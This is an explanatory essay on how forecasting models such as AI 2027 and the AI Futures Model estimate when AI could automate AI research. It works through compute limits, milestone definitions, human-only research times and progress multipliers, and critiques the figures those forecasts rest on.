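# How compute and human limits set the timeline for automating AI research

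## What do these models predict, and what limits the pace of AI research?

Forecasting models of AI research automation estimate when AI systems will be able to do the work of the people who build AI, and how fast AI will improve after that. Those people are researchers and engineers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who look for better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using computer chips. If AI takes over that work, each improvement in AI also improves the workforce that makes the next one, and progress may speed up. How much it speeds up depends on what else research needs. Skilled people are scarce, but so is computing power, or "compute", and some experiments take a long time to run no matter how skilled the researchers are.

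Current predictions differ by years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The AI-testing organisation METR predicted a later date in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), using a smaller model with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, meaning that half the simulated futures get there sooner. The evidence that most changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts came out in November, nine months after METR's note, so it explains at least part of the gap.

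### One idea, from hunch to training run

Suppose a researcher suspects that a small change to a model's architecture, the layout of its internal calculations, would let it learn as much with less computing. The researcher first has to decide whether the idea is worth testing, how small a test would be convincing, and which other planned test it should replace. This step takes people's time but almost no chips. Writing and debugging the code also takes mostly human work (or, increasingly, AI work), plus a few tiny trial runs.

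A small model then trains on the chips with the change in place, while the staff do little except watch for crashes. When it finishes, people have to work out whether the change helped, and why. If the result looks good, they repeat the test at a larger scale, because a gain in a small model can vanish in a big one. The few ideas that pass these tests go into the company's next model, whose training run occupies a great many chips for a long time.

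A company runs many of these loops at once. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month in which each team does about one small training run a week, with debugging runs in between. While one team writes code, the chips run other teams' experiments, so they are rarely idle. A team that suddenly codes much faster will therefore have to wait in the queue behind other teams' experiments.

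AI research is messier than a five-step loop. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt to list everything AI researchers do, has more than sixty tasks in six categories. The "running" category alone covers watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the public service online.

Some of these tasks look much easier to automate than others. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. They expected coding, debugging and monitoring runs to be automated first. Forming hypotheses and interpreting results seemed harder to automate, since both require deep reasoning in unfamiliar situations. High-level planning took up relatively little of their time but mattered a great deal to whether a project succeeded. The sample is small and the guesses about timing are now old, but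 later models mostly keep the same order, with AI mastering code before judgement.

Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring) from experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and drawing conclusions from results). In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), "research taste" means skill at selection, which includes setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Taste matters because chips are scarce. If a company has enough chips to run a hundred experiments a month, faster coding won't let it run many more, but better taste will make each one more useful.

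### Where the chips go

AI research uses compute in three ways. Large training runs produce the models that companies release. Experiments test ideas, and the compute they use is called experiment compute. The newest use is running AIs that write code or plan studies, since each copy occupies chips while it works.

Serving paying customers uses the same supply of compute as research, but it accounts for a minority of Anthropic's compute spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

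The final training runs behind released models account for a small share of AI companies' research compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that share at 9.6% of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

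This doesn't fit well with the typical month in *Takeoff Forecast*, where most of the compute goes to the big run and the teams share the rest. If the big run took most of the chips, postponing it would give experiments several times more compute. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, cancelling the final runs would have increased the compute for everything else by only about a tenth. The estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending, not calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the calculations was probably higher.

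AI workers also compete with experiments for chips. The AI 2027 definitions assume a company uses 5% of its compute to run AI workers, which barely reduces the compute available for experiments. A company that wanted far more AI workers would have to take chips from other uses, such as experiments.

### Software progress and hardware growth

AI improves when companies use more compute, which comes from larger budgets and from more and better chips (hardware growth). It also improves when better algorithms, data and methods get more capability out of the same compute (software progress).

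Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined the two in one quantity:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

The unit of physical compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If one FLOP with 2025 software does as much as ten FLOP with 2020 software, then software efficiency has risen tenfold, and a training run that uses the same number of FLOP counts as ten times larger. Physical compute equals the number of FLOP a dollar buys times the dollars spent. Because these two factors and software efficiency multiply together, their growth rates add, and fast growth in one can make up for slow growth in another.

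Companies have expanded their hardware very fast just by spending more. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But AI can't quickly speed up hardware growth by having good ideas, because a better chip design takes a long time to reach factories and data centres. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, so Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software and ask how far AI could get with no increase in training compute. They consider the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI keeps improving its own software.

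### Where the models came from

The earlier forecasts predicted when advanced AI would arrive by estimating how much compute it would need. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used the human brain to estimate the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Older brain comparisons had not estimated training compute or forecast how better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The report's median date was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing the current boom, but judges that date no longer plausible.

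Davidson's model added the feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do 20% of them. In the best-guess simulation, crossing that gap took about 12 years with growing human investment alone and about 5 years with AI's help. The calculation in AI 2027 is similar, except that humans in Davidson's model could keep buying more chips.

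Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) added the wider economy. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, and the model calculates how to divide compute between training AI and running it. According to the AI Futures Project, it predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its median settings. Neither Davidson's model nor *GATE* was designed to describe carefully what happens after AI does all the research, which is a major focus of the next two models.

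*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, estimates how fast the later part of the scenario could go. It assumes that AI masters coding in March 2027 and gives a median of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for advanced AI, though their medians were somewhat later.

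In December 2025 the same group replaced its forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which covers the years before and after full coding automation in one simulation. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About one of those five years came from including experiment compute as an input, because the old timelines model counted only labour.

### A ladder of skills

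Both models from this group track progress by milestones, most of which compare AI with the staff of a leading AI company. The milestone definitions changed between the two models.

| Milestone | In AI 2027 | In the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Codes as well as the company's best engineer, 30 times faster, with 30 agents per human researcher, on 5% of the company's compute | Kept for comparison with AI 2027 |
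| Automated Coder (AC) | Not used | Can replace the entire coding staff, on 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does everything the best researcher does, 30 times faster and with 30 agents per human researcher | Matches the best researcher's taste and can also replace the coding staff |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Leads the best researcher by twice that researcher's lead over the median colleague, with the same speed and numbers as SAR | The same doubled lead, without the thirtyfold requirements |
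| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Leads the best professional by twice that person's lead over the median one, at every cognitive task | The same doubled lead, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

SC and AC are easy to confuse, but SC is harder to reach. An AC only has to let a project with no human coders move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. An SC requires many copies working thirty times as fast as the best engineer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says AC arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. "Full coding automation" can refer to either milestone, so even the same forecasters can give two different dates for it.

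People may still be choosing the experiments when AI reaches either coding milestone. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's main scenario, elite scientists direct large teams of AI agents. Getting from there to SAR depends mostly on research taste and could take very little time. If coding is the last skill AI learns, the first SC will already be a SAR.

AI 2027 measures the lead in the SIAR definition as a ratio, so doubling the lead means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, a SIAR's work is worth sixteen times the best researcher's. The AI Futures Model instead measures the lead in standard deviations, a statistical unit of spread.

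### The basic calculation

AI 2027 turns the gaps between milestones into dates with two numbers. Human-only time is how long human researchers would need to get AI from one milestone to the next without AI's help, with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. The progress multiplier is the number of weeks of software progress without AI that equal one week with it. Then

calendar time = human-only time ÷ progress multiplier

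Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between two milestones would take four human-only years to cross, and that AI speeds up research by a constant multiplier of 5. Crossing it would take 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years, or about ten months. That time doubles to about nineteen months if the gap is eight human-only years or if the multiplier is 2.5. In practice the multiplier should grow as AI improves, so the forecasters' simulations raise it gradually between milestones.

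The progress multiplier is different from labour uplift, though the two are easily confused. Labour uplift is how much AI multiplies researchers' effective work, not counting time spent waiting for chips. Lifland and colleagues point out that speeding up overall progress by some factor is much more significant than making employees more productive by the same factor. An engineer who writes code ten times faster has a coding uplift of 10, but the company's progress multiplier may be barely above 1 if its experiments were already waiting for chips.

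Scarce chips therefore lengthen the human-only time, because the imagined human researchers can't close a gap with a bigger training run. They also limit the multiplier, because AI workers have to wait for experiments just as people do.

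## How long would human researchers alone take to close each gap?

Kokotajlo and Lifland get their human-only times from a thought experiment. In March 2027 OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in the AI 2027 scenario, has just built a superhuman coder (SC), and its researchers must build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) without the SC's help. Staff and chips stay fixed, and no training run may use more compute than the one that produced the SC. Researchers may experiment on AI models and use AI in fixed supporting roles, such as generating training data, but they must choose, code and run the experiments themselves.

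The human-only time measures how hard the next step is. Nobody expects a company to take that step with human researchers alone, and a step that would take them 19 years could take a few calendar months once AI does the work.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

An SC codes as well as the best engineer but may lack research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't know what an SC would lack, so they listed the possibilities and estimated how likely each one was and how long human researchers alone would take to close the gap.

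| What separates the first SC from a SAR | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that take no more compute than the SC's | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that take much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The 15% reflects how bad people are at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. Great scientists and great engineers may rely on the same habits of planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. If so, training that produces one might also produce the other.

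If it doesn't, the AI probably needs to train in different environments. A training environment is a set of tasks with a way to score the results. For research, the tasks might be to replicate a paper or predict an experiment's outcome. These are hard to score because there is often no right answer to check against. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that coding has the same problem, since no simple test shows whether a program does what the lead scientist intended, and that anyone who has built an SC must have found a way around it. They guess that engineers using that method would need a year or more to design, build and test the new environments.

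Some practice tasks could require a lot of compute, though. A large research project that occupies a team of agents for what would be years of work uses far more than a medium-sized coding job. The thought experiment rules out a bigger training run, so the staff would have to find more efficient algorithms before they could train on such projects.

The last row covers the possibility that current methods can't produce a SAR. Research may depend on learning from very few examples in a way that engineering does not, or the training methods may only work where scoring is quick and reliable. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers would need years, but not decades, to overcome such a barrier, because they overcame several comparable ones in game-playing AI within the past decade. They add that most obstacles that could prevent a SAR in 2027 would have prevented the SC too.

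That argument depends on the forecast's assumption that an SC arrives in March 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explains that early coding automation would suggest AI needs relatively little compute and algorithmic progress to improve. If the SC arrives years later, the remaining gaps are probably wider too.

Leaving aside the 15% chance of zero years, the other 85% consists of 25 parts at 2 years and 60 parts at 5, so the weighted average is (25 × 2 + 60 × 5) ÷ 85, or about 4.1 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland approximate this mixture with a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where equal steps are equal ratios. They summarize the result as a 15% chance of zero years, and otherwise a median of 4 years with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10. Including the zeros, the median is about 3.4 years, the figure Steve Newman uses in *AI 2027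 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast.

### From superhuman to superintelligent researcher

The forecasters estimate the next gap, to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), by extrapolating from the gap between the company's median and best researchers. By definition, a SIAR's lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured in ratios. So if the forecasters know how much effort it takes to improve an AI from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's, they can estimate the effort for a jump twice as large.

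They assume, much as Davidson did in 2023, that each doubling of total research effort to date multiplies the AI's skill by the same factor. A jump twice as large on a log scale therefore takes twice as many doublings.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put the effort behind an AI of median skill at about 10 years of research at 2025's level. Suppose reaching SAR takes 5 more, for a total of 15. Total effort has then grown by a factor of 1.5, which is log2(1.5), or 0.585, doublings. Twice that is 1.17 doublings, a factor of 2.25. The total must rise from 15 years to 33.75, and 15 of those are already done:

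human-only time = 15 × 2^(2·log2(15/10)) − 15 ≈ 19 years

The power and the logarithm cancel, so this equals 15 × (15/10)² − 15. If reaching SAR takes 10 more years instead of 5, the answer is 20 × (20/10)² − 20 = 60 years.

The calculation doesn't require knowing how much better the best researcher is than the median one, or how much skill a doubling adds. It assumes that every doubling adds the same amount. The forecasters expect each doubling to add less over time, but think the effect would be small over a short period.

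The 5-year figure is the 4-year median for SC to SAR plus a little extra, because AI would probably match the median researcher slightly before it qualified as an SC. Excellent coding can make up for below-average taste. In the simulation, the 5-year figure varies, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The resulting SAR-to-SIAR time has a median of 19 years and an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. Putting 1 and 25 directly into the formula gives nearly the same range, 2.3 to 394 years.

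The top of that range looks too high by the forecast's own figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland justify the 25 by recalling a 90th percentile of 20 years for SC to SAR, but the interval they had adopted for that gap ends at 10. Adding their allowance of up to 3 years for the earlier start gives 13, and the formula then gives 99 years, a quarter of 394. (Even the 3 is generous, because it stands for three calendar months at five times the normal speed, or 15 months of human-only work.) The median hardly changes, but the tail is an input to the next estimate, where it matters much more.

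### From superintelligent researcher to superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) differs from a SIAR in two ways. First, it is compared with a whole profession rather than one company. The profession's median member is weaker, so a doubled lead is larger. Second, ASI must have that lead at every cognitive task, whereas a SIAR needs it only in AI research. In a reply to comments on Newman's critique, one of the forecast's authors estimated the first difference at about 0.75 of a SAR-to-SIAR jump and the second at about 0.5. The total is 1.25 jumps, which the forecasters raised to 1.5 to allow for diminishing returns. Their 80% interval runs from 0.3 to 7.5 jumps.

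The half-jump is the least argued-for part of the estimate. Newman objects in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* that many fields can't be learned inside a laboratory. Waymo has worked on self-driving cars for about twenty years, but its engineers learned only from real use that idle cars crowded into a San Francisco parking lot at night would honk at each other. The forecast's defence is that long research projects teach general skills that carry over to other work, and that an AI able to learn from very little data would pick up the rest quickly. Its authors agree they didn't justify this thoroughly.

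The result is a median of 95 years and an 80% interval from 2.4 to 1,000,000. A little algebra shows where the million comes from. Let R be the factor by which total effort grows between the AI of median skill and the SAR, so that R is 1.5 in the worked example. A full SAR-to-SIAR jump multiplies total effort by R², and 1.5 jumps multiply it by R³. The total at ASI is then

10 × R × R² × R³ = 10 × R⁶ years

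With R at 1.5, the total is 114 years. Of those, 34 have passed by the time of the SIAR, which leaves 80, close to the simulated median. But R is raised to the sixth power, so any uncertainty about R becomes far larger in the total. If the SAR took 25 years after the AI of median skill, R is 3.5 and the total is over 18,000 years. If ASI also takes 3 jumps instead of 1.5, which is well inside the forecasters' interval, the exponent rises to 9 and the total is nearly 790,000 years.

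Kokotajlo and Lifland think the top of the interval is probably too high. But they find it conceivable that software progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow dramatically before ASI, and this formula represents that possibility with a huge number. Few people, if any, would consider the difference between 20,000 years and a million meaningful.

### A second set of forecasters

Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also estimated how long the step from SC to SAR would take, and three of them estimated the step from SAR to SIAR. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) explains why they expected slower progress overall. The forecasters' figures are easy to misread because some are human-only times and others are calendar times with AI's help.

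| Gap | Kind of time | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | Human-only | 15% zero, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | – |
| SC to SAR | Calendar | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 years (0 to 2.1) |
| SAR to SIAR | Human-only | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 years (1.75 to 27) |
| SAR to SIAR | Calendar | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1) |

FutureSearch estimates a shorter human-only time from SAR to SIAR than Kokotajlo and Lifland do, but a calendar time more than three times as long, so they must disagree about how much AI speeds up the work. Dividing the median human-only time by the median calendar time is crude, but it suggests an average speed-up of about 12 for FutureSearch and about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. This fits FutureSearch's main objection that real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years to give results.

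FutureSearch's forecasters also estimated the SAR-to-SIAR gap on the assumption that a SAR arrives in 2027, which they thought unlikely. Their median date for the SC alone was 2033, according to Schwarz in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. If a SAR did arrive in 2027, AI research would have turned out to be easier than they expected, so their estimate of the gap in a more typical future might well be longer than 11.5 years.

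### How much weight can these numbers bear?

Almost every input is somebody's judgement, including the case probabilities, the 10 years of past effort and the number of jumps to ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer saying so in December 2025. On AXRP, Lifland called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. AI researchers can imagine having a tenth of their usual compute, and the forecasters used survey answers of that kind to estimate the speed-up from AI, but nobody has spent a decade doing AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo supplied some of the human-only figures himself, and Lifland extrapolated from his ideas to further milestones.

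Critics disagree about whether the guesses are too short or too long. Newman pointed out that the medians add up to well over a century and rest on a series of intuitive leaps, each depending on the one before. He also suspected the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a reasonable worry, but Lifland gave it little weight because his own past errors had gone the other way. In three years, his median date for human-level AI had moved from around 2060 to around 2031. Another commenter thought the human-only times were somewhat too long.

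The estimates depend partly on how a SAR is defined. Newman first took a SAR to be an AI that is good at what people with the job title "AI researcher" do. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he accepts a correction from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a SAR has to beat people at every task that would otherwise hold research up. Greenblatt thinks this probably means nearly everything except vision. Newman says he might lengthen his estimate of the time to SAR as a result. I think he should, since two years of building training environments seems short for an AI that broad. But the broader definition also shortens the final gap, because a SAR that is already good at nearly everything has less left to learn on the way to ASI.

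The way the estimates depend on one another worries me more than any single guess.

The human-only time from SAR to SIAR depends almost entirely on the time to SAR. If going from an AI of median skill to a SAR takes 2 years, the formula gives 5 years for the next gap. If it takes 5 years, the formula gives 19 years, and if it takes 10, the formula gives 60. The result also depends on the guess that past effort amounts to 10 years. If it were 20, the 19 years would fall to 14, because 5 more years would be a smaller fraction of the total.

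Progress after the SAR may also be fast even if the SAR takes a long time to reach. If the missing piece is a scientific advance that takes ten years to find, progress might be quick once researchers have it. But under the formula, a ten-year wait implies steeply diminishing returns, so it predicts a 60-year gap. AI Futures Project later called its estimate of the returns to research crude because it had derived the estimate by working backwards from the SC-to-SAR time. Its newer model is based instead on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability at other tasks.

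Better data on human-only times will be hard to get. Before AI assistants were useful, researchers worked without them, but their staffs and chip supplies were growing fast. Now researchers use AI every day. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said that METR can hardly measure AI's effect on productivity any more because no one wants to give it up.

Even after AI crosses a gap, we can't work out how long humans alone would have taken without an independent estimate of the speed-up. If a company goes from SC to SAR in six months, that could mean 2.5 human-only years at a speed-up of 5, or 5 human-only years at a speed-up of 10.

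## How is human research time converted into AI research time?

The median times humans alone would need to cross the three gaps between a superhuman coder and superintelligence add up to about 118 years. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to cross all three in about one year. They assume that AI makes software research 5 times faster at the start of that year and 2,000 times faster by the end.

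### What the multiplier compares

The progress multiplier compares two hypothetical versions of the leading AI company, one that freely uses its AIs to speed up its software research and one that is banned from doing so. The multiplier is how many times faster the first company's software improves than the second's. Neither company may increase its compute by more than a token amount. The ban covers only AIs newer than 2024, so help from older chatbots counts as part of normal human research.

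The multiplier also depends on how many researchers the company without AI is assumed to have. If a real company laid off half its researchers because AI had taken over their work, comparing it with a company staffed by only the remaining humans would make the multiplier jump, even though the AI had not improved. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore compare every company with the same imaginary one, whose staff and chips keep growing at the rate they would have without research automation. They call this the least bad solution they have found.

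The multiplier includes time waiting for experiments, unlike most figures that companies publish about their use of AI. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. This figure measures output, not how much sooner OpenAI finds better algorithms.

The multiplier also leaves out growth in compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. In their scenario the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so overall AI progress is (1.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI. With a multiplier of 25, it would be 13 times as fast. When the multiplier is large, the overall speedup is about half the multiplier.

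A high multiplier doesn't guarantee that fast progress will last. Suppose human researchers halve the compute needed to train a certain model every year and would run out of improvements after ten years. AI with a multiplier of 100 would halve the compute every 3.65 days but run out of improvements after 36.5 days.

This is why the forecasters can divide human-only time by the multiplier. The human-only time already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so the division compares humans and AI at the same stage of research. In the AXRP interview, Lifland explains that a companion model, which forecast when the SC would arrive, wrongly assumed that a constant multiplier of 2 would keep the growth rate of software efficiency doubled. The growth would actually slow again as the easy improvements ran out.

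### A superhuman coder: about 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder (SC) would speed up the coding part of research about 100 times, but research as a whole far less, because experiments would still take time. So they listed ways a company could use almost unlimited coding to get more research out of the same chips.

| Effect of the SC | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Moving chips quickly to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
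| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running fancier experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Shared blind spots, since all copies are alike | 0.8 to 1 |

Multiplying the log-scale midpoints of these ranges gives 5.8. The forecasters' simulation also gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10.

The largest factor comes from concentrating chips on the best project. Suppose a company gives its best team 20% of its chips. Giving that team all of them today might make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment is ready almost at once, so the team could go about 5 times as fast. But the other teams would have to stop, so the company gains only if the favoured project is worth more than the ones it displaces, or if getting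 results sooner leads to better experiments. The forecasters can only guess how much more it is worth, which is presumably why they count this factor as 1.5 to 3 rather than 5.

They also considered effects missing from the list. An SC could build better training environments and would help somewhat with choosing experiments, both of which would raise the figure. But the time people need to think and plan might slow research down sooner than expected. They settled on 5, which they described as just a guess.

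### A superhuman researcher: 417, 26 or 24

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would choose the experiments as well as code them. In the scenario, OpenBrain has computing power equal to about 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2027. The forecasters calculate that 5% of that computing power could run 200,000 copies of the AI, a workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best researchers working at 30 times human speed. They estimate the effect on research in three ways.

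One was to extend the list of factors they had used for the SC. They added further gains from planning, debugging and smaller experiments. They also added two gains in research taste, a factor of 2 to 8 from putting more minds on each decision and a factor of 1.5 to 5 from having better minds, and allowed for a bigger loss from shared blind spots. Together with the SC's own speed-up, these factors gave a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.

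Kokotajlo and Lifland set this result aside because it "feels too high" and because they trusted the other two estimates more. That was probably right, but it should also reduce confidence in the SC's multiplier, which came from the same method, and they mention this as a reason their 5 could be too high. A rough calculation shows how much it might matter. Raising 417 to the power of about 0.53 gives 25, the figure they finally chose. Raising 5.8 to the same power gives an SC multiplier of only about 2.6.

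Their next estimate starts from a simpler situation, in which every researcher at OpenBrain works 30 times as fast but the chips stay the same. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much compute for every hour of thinking. So the forecasters asked some researchers how much a shortage of compute slows them down.

In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast their research would go with a tenth of their current compute. The median answer was 60% of the normal speed, and the answers ranged from 20% to 100%. One person gave separate answers for theoretical and empirical work, and the forecasters counted both. A larger Twitter poll, with 185 answers, asked only about having ten times as much compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times the normal speed.

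Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at leading AI companies depend more on compute than the people in the Slack poll, so they lowered the 60% to 40%. To extend this from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, they assumed that every tenfold cut has the same proportional effect:

speed with 1/30 of the compute = 0.4^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 0.26

They wrote 0.22, apparently by mistake, and multiplied it by 30 to get a speed-up of about 7. The correct speed-up is nearly 8, so the mistake makes little difference. The adjustment from the poll's median of 60% to 40% matters much more, because without it the speed-up would have been about 14. Individual answers to the poll imply speed-ups from about 3 to 30.

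The forecasters then changed the imaginary situation until it matched a SAR.

| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times as fast | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 (90% interval 1.5 to 6) |
| All are as good as the company's best | 2.5 (90% interval 1.25 to 5) |
| All think alike | 0.25 to 0.95 |
| Total | 26 (90% interval 8 to 139) |

The factor of 3 for extra researchers is a guess. When chips are scarce, extra researchers can still check each experiment before it runs, stop it as soon as they have learned enough from it, and work on theory that needs few chips. The forecasters disagreed about whether to adjust for AIs not sleeping. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10, while Kokotajlo preferred to keep it at 7.

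The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends of the forecasters, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The forecasters had guessed 4 before they saw the answers, and the median answer was 6.25. Because a real company already has some excellent people, the forecasters assumed that its current staff is halfway between the two cases on a log scale. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher would then multiply the speed of research by the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

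The last estimate uses interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies estimated how much faster overall AI progress would be with 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to estimate software progress alone, then multiplied it by the same 2.5 for better researchers, which gave 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

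The forecasters were surprised that their two estimates, 26 and 24, came out so close, and chose 25. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both estimates include the 2.5 from the survey of eight friends, so an error there would shift them together. The forecasters also reduced the 26 for lost diversity, but not the 24. For the 24, the interviewees imagined copies of every employee, who would still have different strengths and blind spots. Replacing them all with copies of the best researcher loses that variety. If the forecasters had applied the middle of the range they used for the 26, the 24 would have fallen to about 12.

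Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also gives a lower estimate. It uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, for how many times faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over all of AI research. The comparison isn't exact, since an AI could do all the research without being as fast or as numerous as a SAR. The estimate is also relative to the recent pace of progress, which already includes some help from AI.

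The interviews may help explain why the list of factors gave such a high answer. Forethought also asked about separate gains, such as experiments without bugs and better use of resources. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation, these multiply to a geometric mean of 14, almost three times the 5 that the same people gave directly. One researcher expected 60 years of progress to take 3 years, a speed-up of 20, but gave separate gains that multiply to at least 400. Some of those gains applied only to the experimental part of a project, so multiplying them is a little unfair. They probably also overlap. For example, if better planning makes an experiment unnecessary, nobody can save more compute by stopping it early.

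### Beyond the human range: 250 and 2,000

No one has worked with a researcher far better than the best human, so the multipliers for the last two milestones are extrapolations from differences between people. The eight friends also estimated how much of the gap between median and best researchers was due to research taste alone, and their median answer was 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this figure beyond SAR because they expect taste to matter most once engineering is no longer scarce.

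A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is defined as two such jumps above the best human. Two jumps multiply progress by 3.25², or about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The forecasters put ASI another 1.25 SAR-to-SIAR jumps above SIAR, so the same rule would multiply progress by 10^1.25, or about 18. They reduced this to 8 because they expected diminishing returns, which brought the multiplier to 2,000.

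These figures assume that taste can keep improving well past the human limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the best researchers are far ahead of good ones, and that this gap shows no sign of leveling off near the top. They speculate that a human population a thousand or a million times larger would include someone with about ten times better taste than today's best researchers. They think AI could improve at choosing experiments by at least a factor of 1,000.

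One of the researchers Forethought interviewed took the opposite view. This researcher thought that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. If so, the multiplier might never get far above 25, however intelligent the AI became. A survey of differences between human researchers can't settle this, because even if it shows that the best are several times better than the median, it can't show whether anything could be ten times better than the best.

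### From 118 years to ten months

Kokotajlo and Lifland make the multiplier rise exponentially as AI crosses a gap. If the multiplier is m₀ at the start of a gap and m₁ at the end, and the gap takes H human-only years, then after x of those years the multiplier is

m(x) = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^(x/H)

Halfway from SC to SAR, for example, it is the square root of 5 × 25, or about 11. A short stretch of research that would take humans dx years takes AI dx ÷ m(x) years. Adding up all the stretches from x = 0 to x = H gives

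calendar time = H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) ÷ ln(m₁/m₀)

For the gap from SC to SAR, H is 4, m₀ is 5 and m₁ is 25. The calendar time is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ ln 5 = 0.64 ÷ 1.61, or about 0.40 years. The same calculation applies to the other gaps.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
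| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total | 118 | | 0.86 | |

The published medians come from a simulation that draws the human-only times at random. For the first gap, the published figure is lower partly because it includes the 15% chance that the SC is already a SAR. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, and the formula then gives 0.34.

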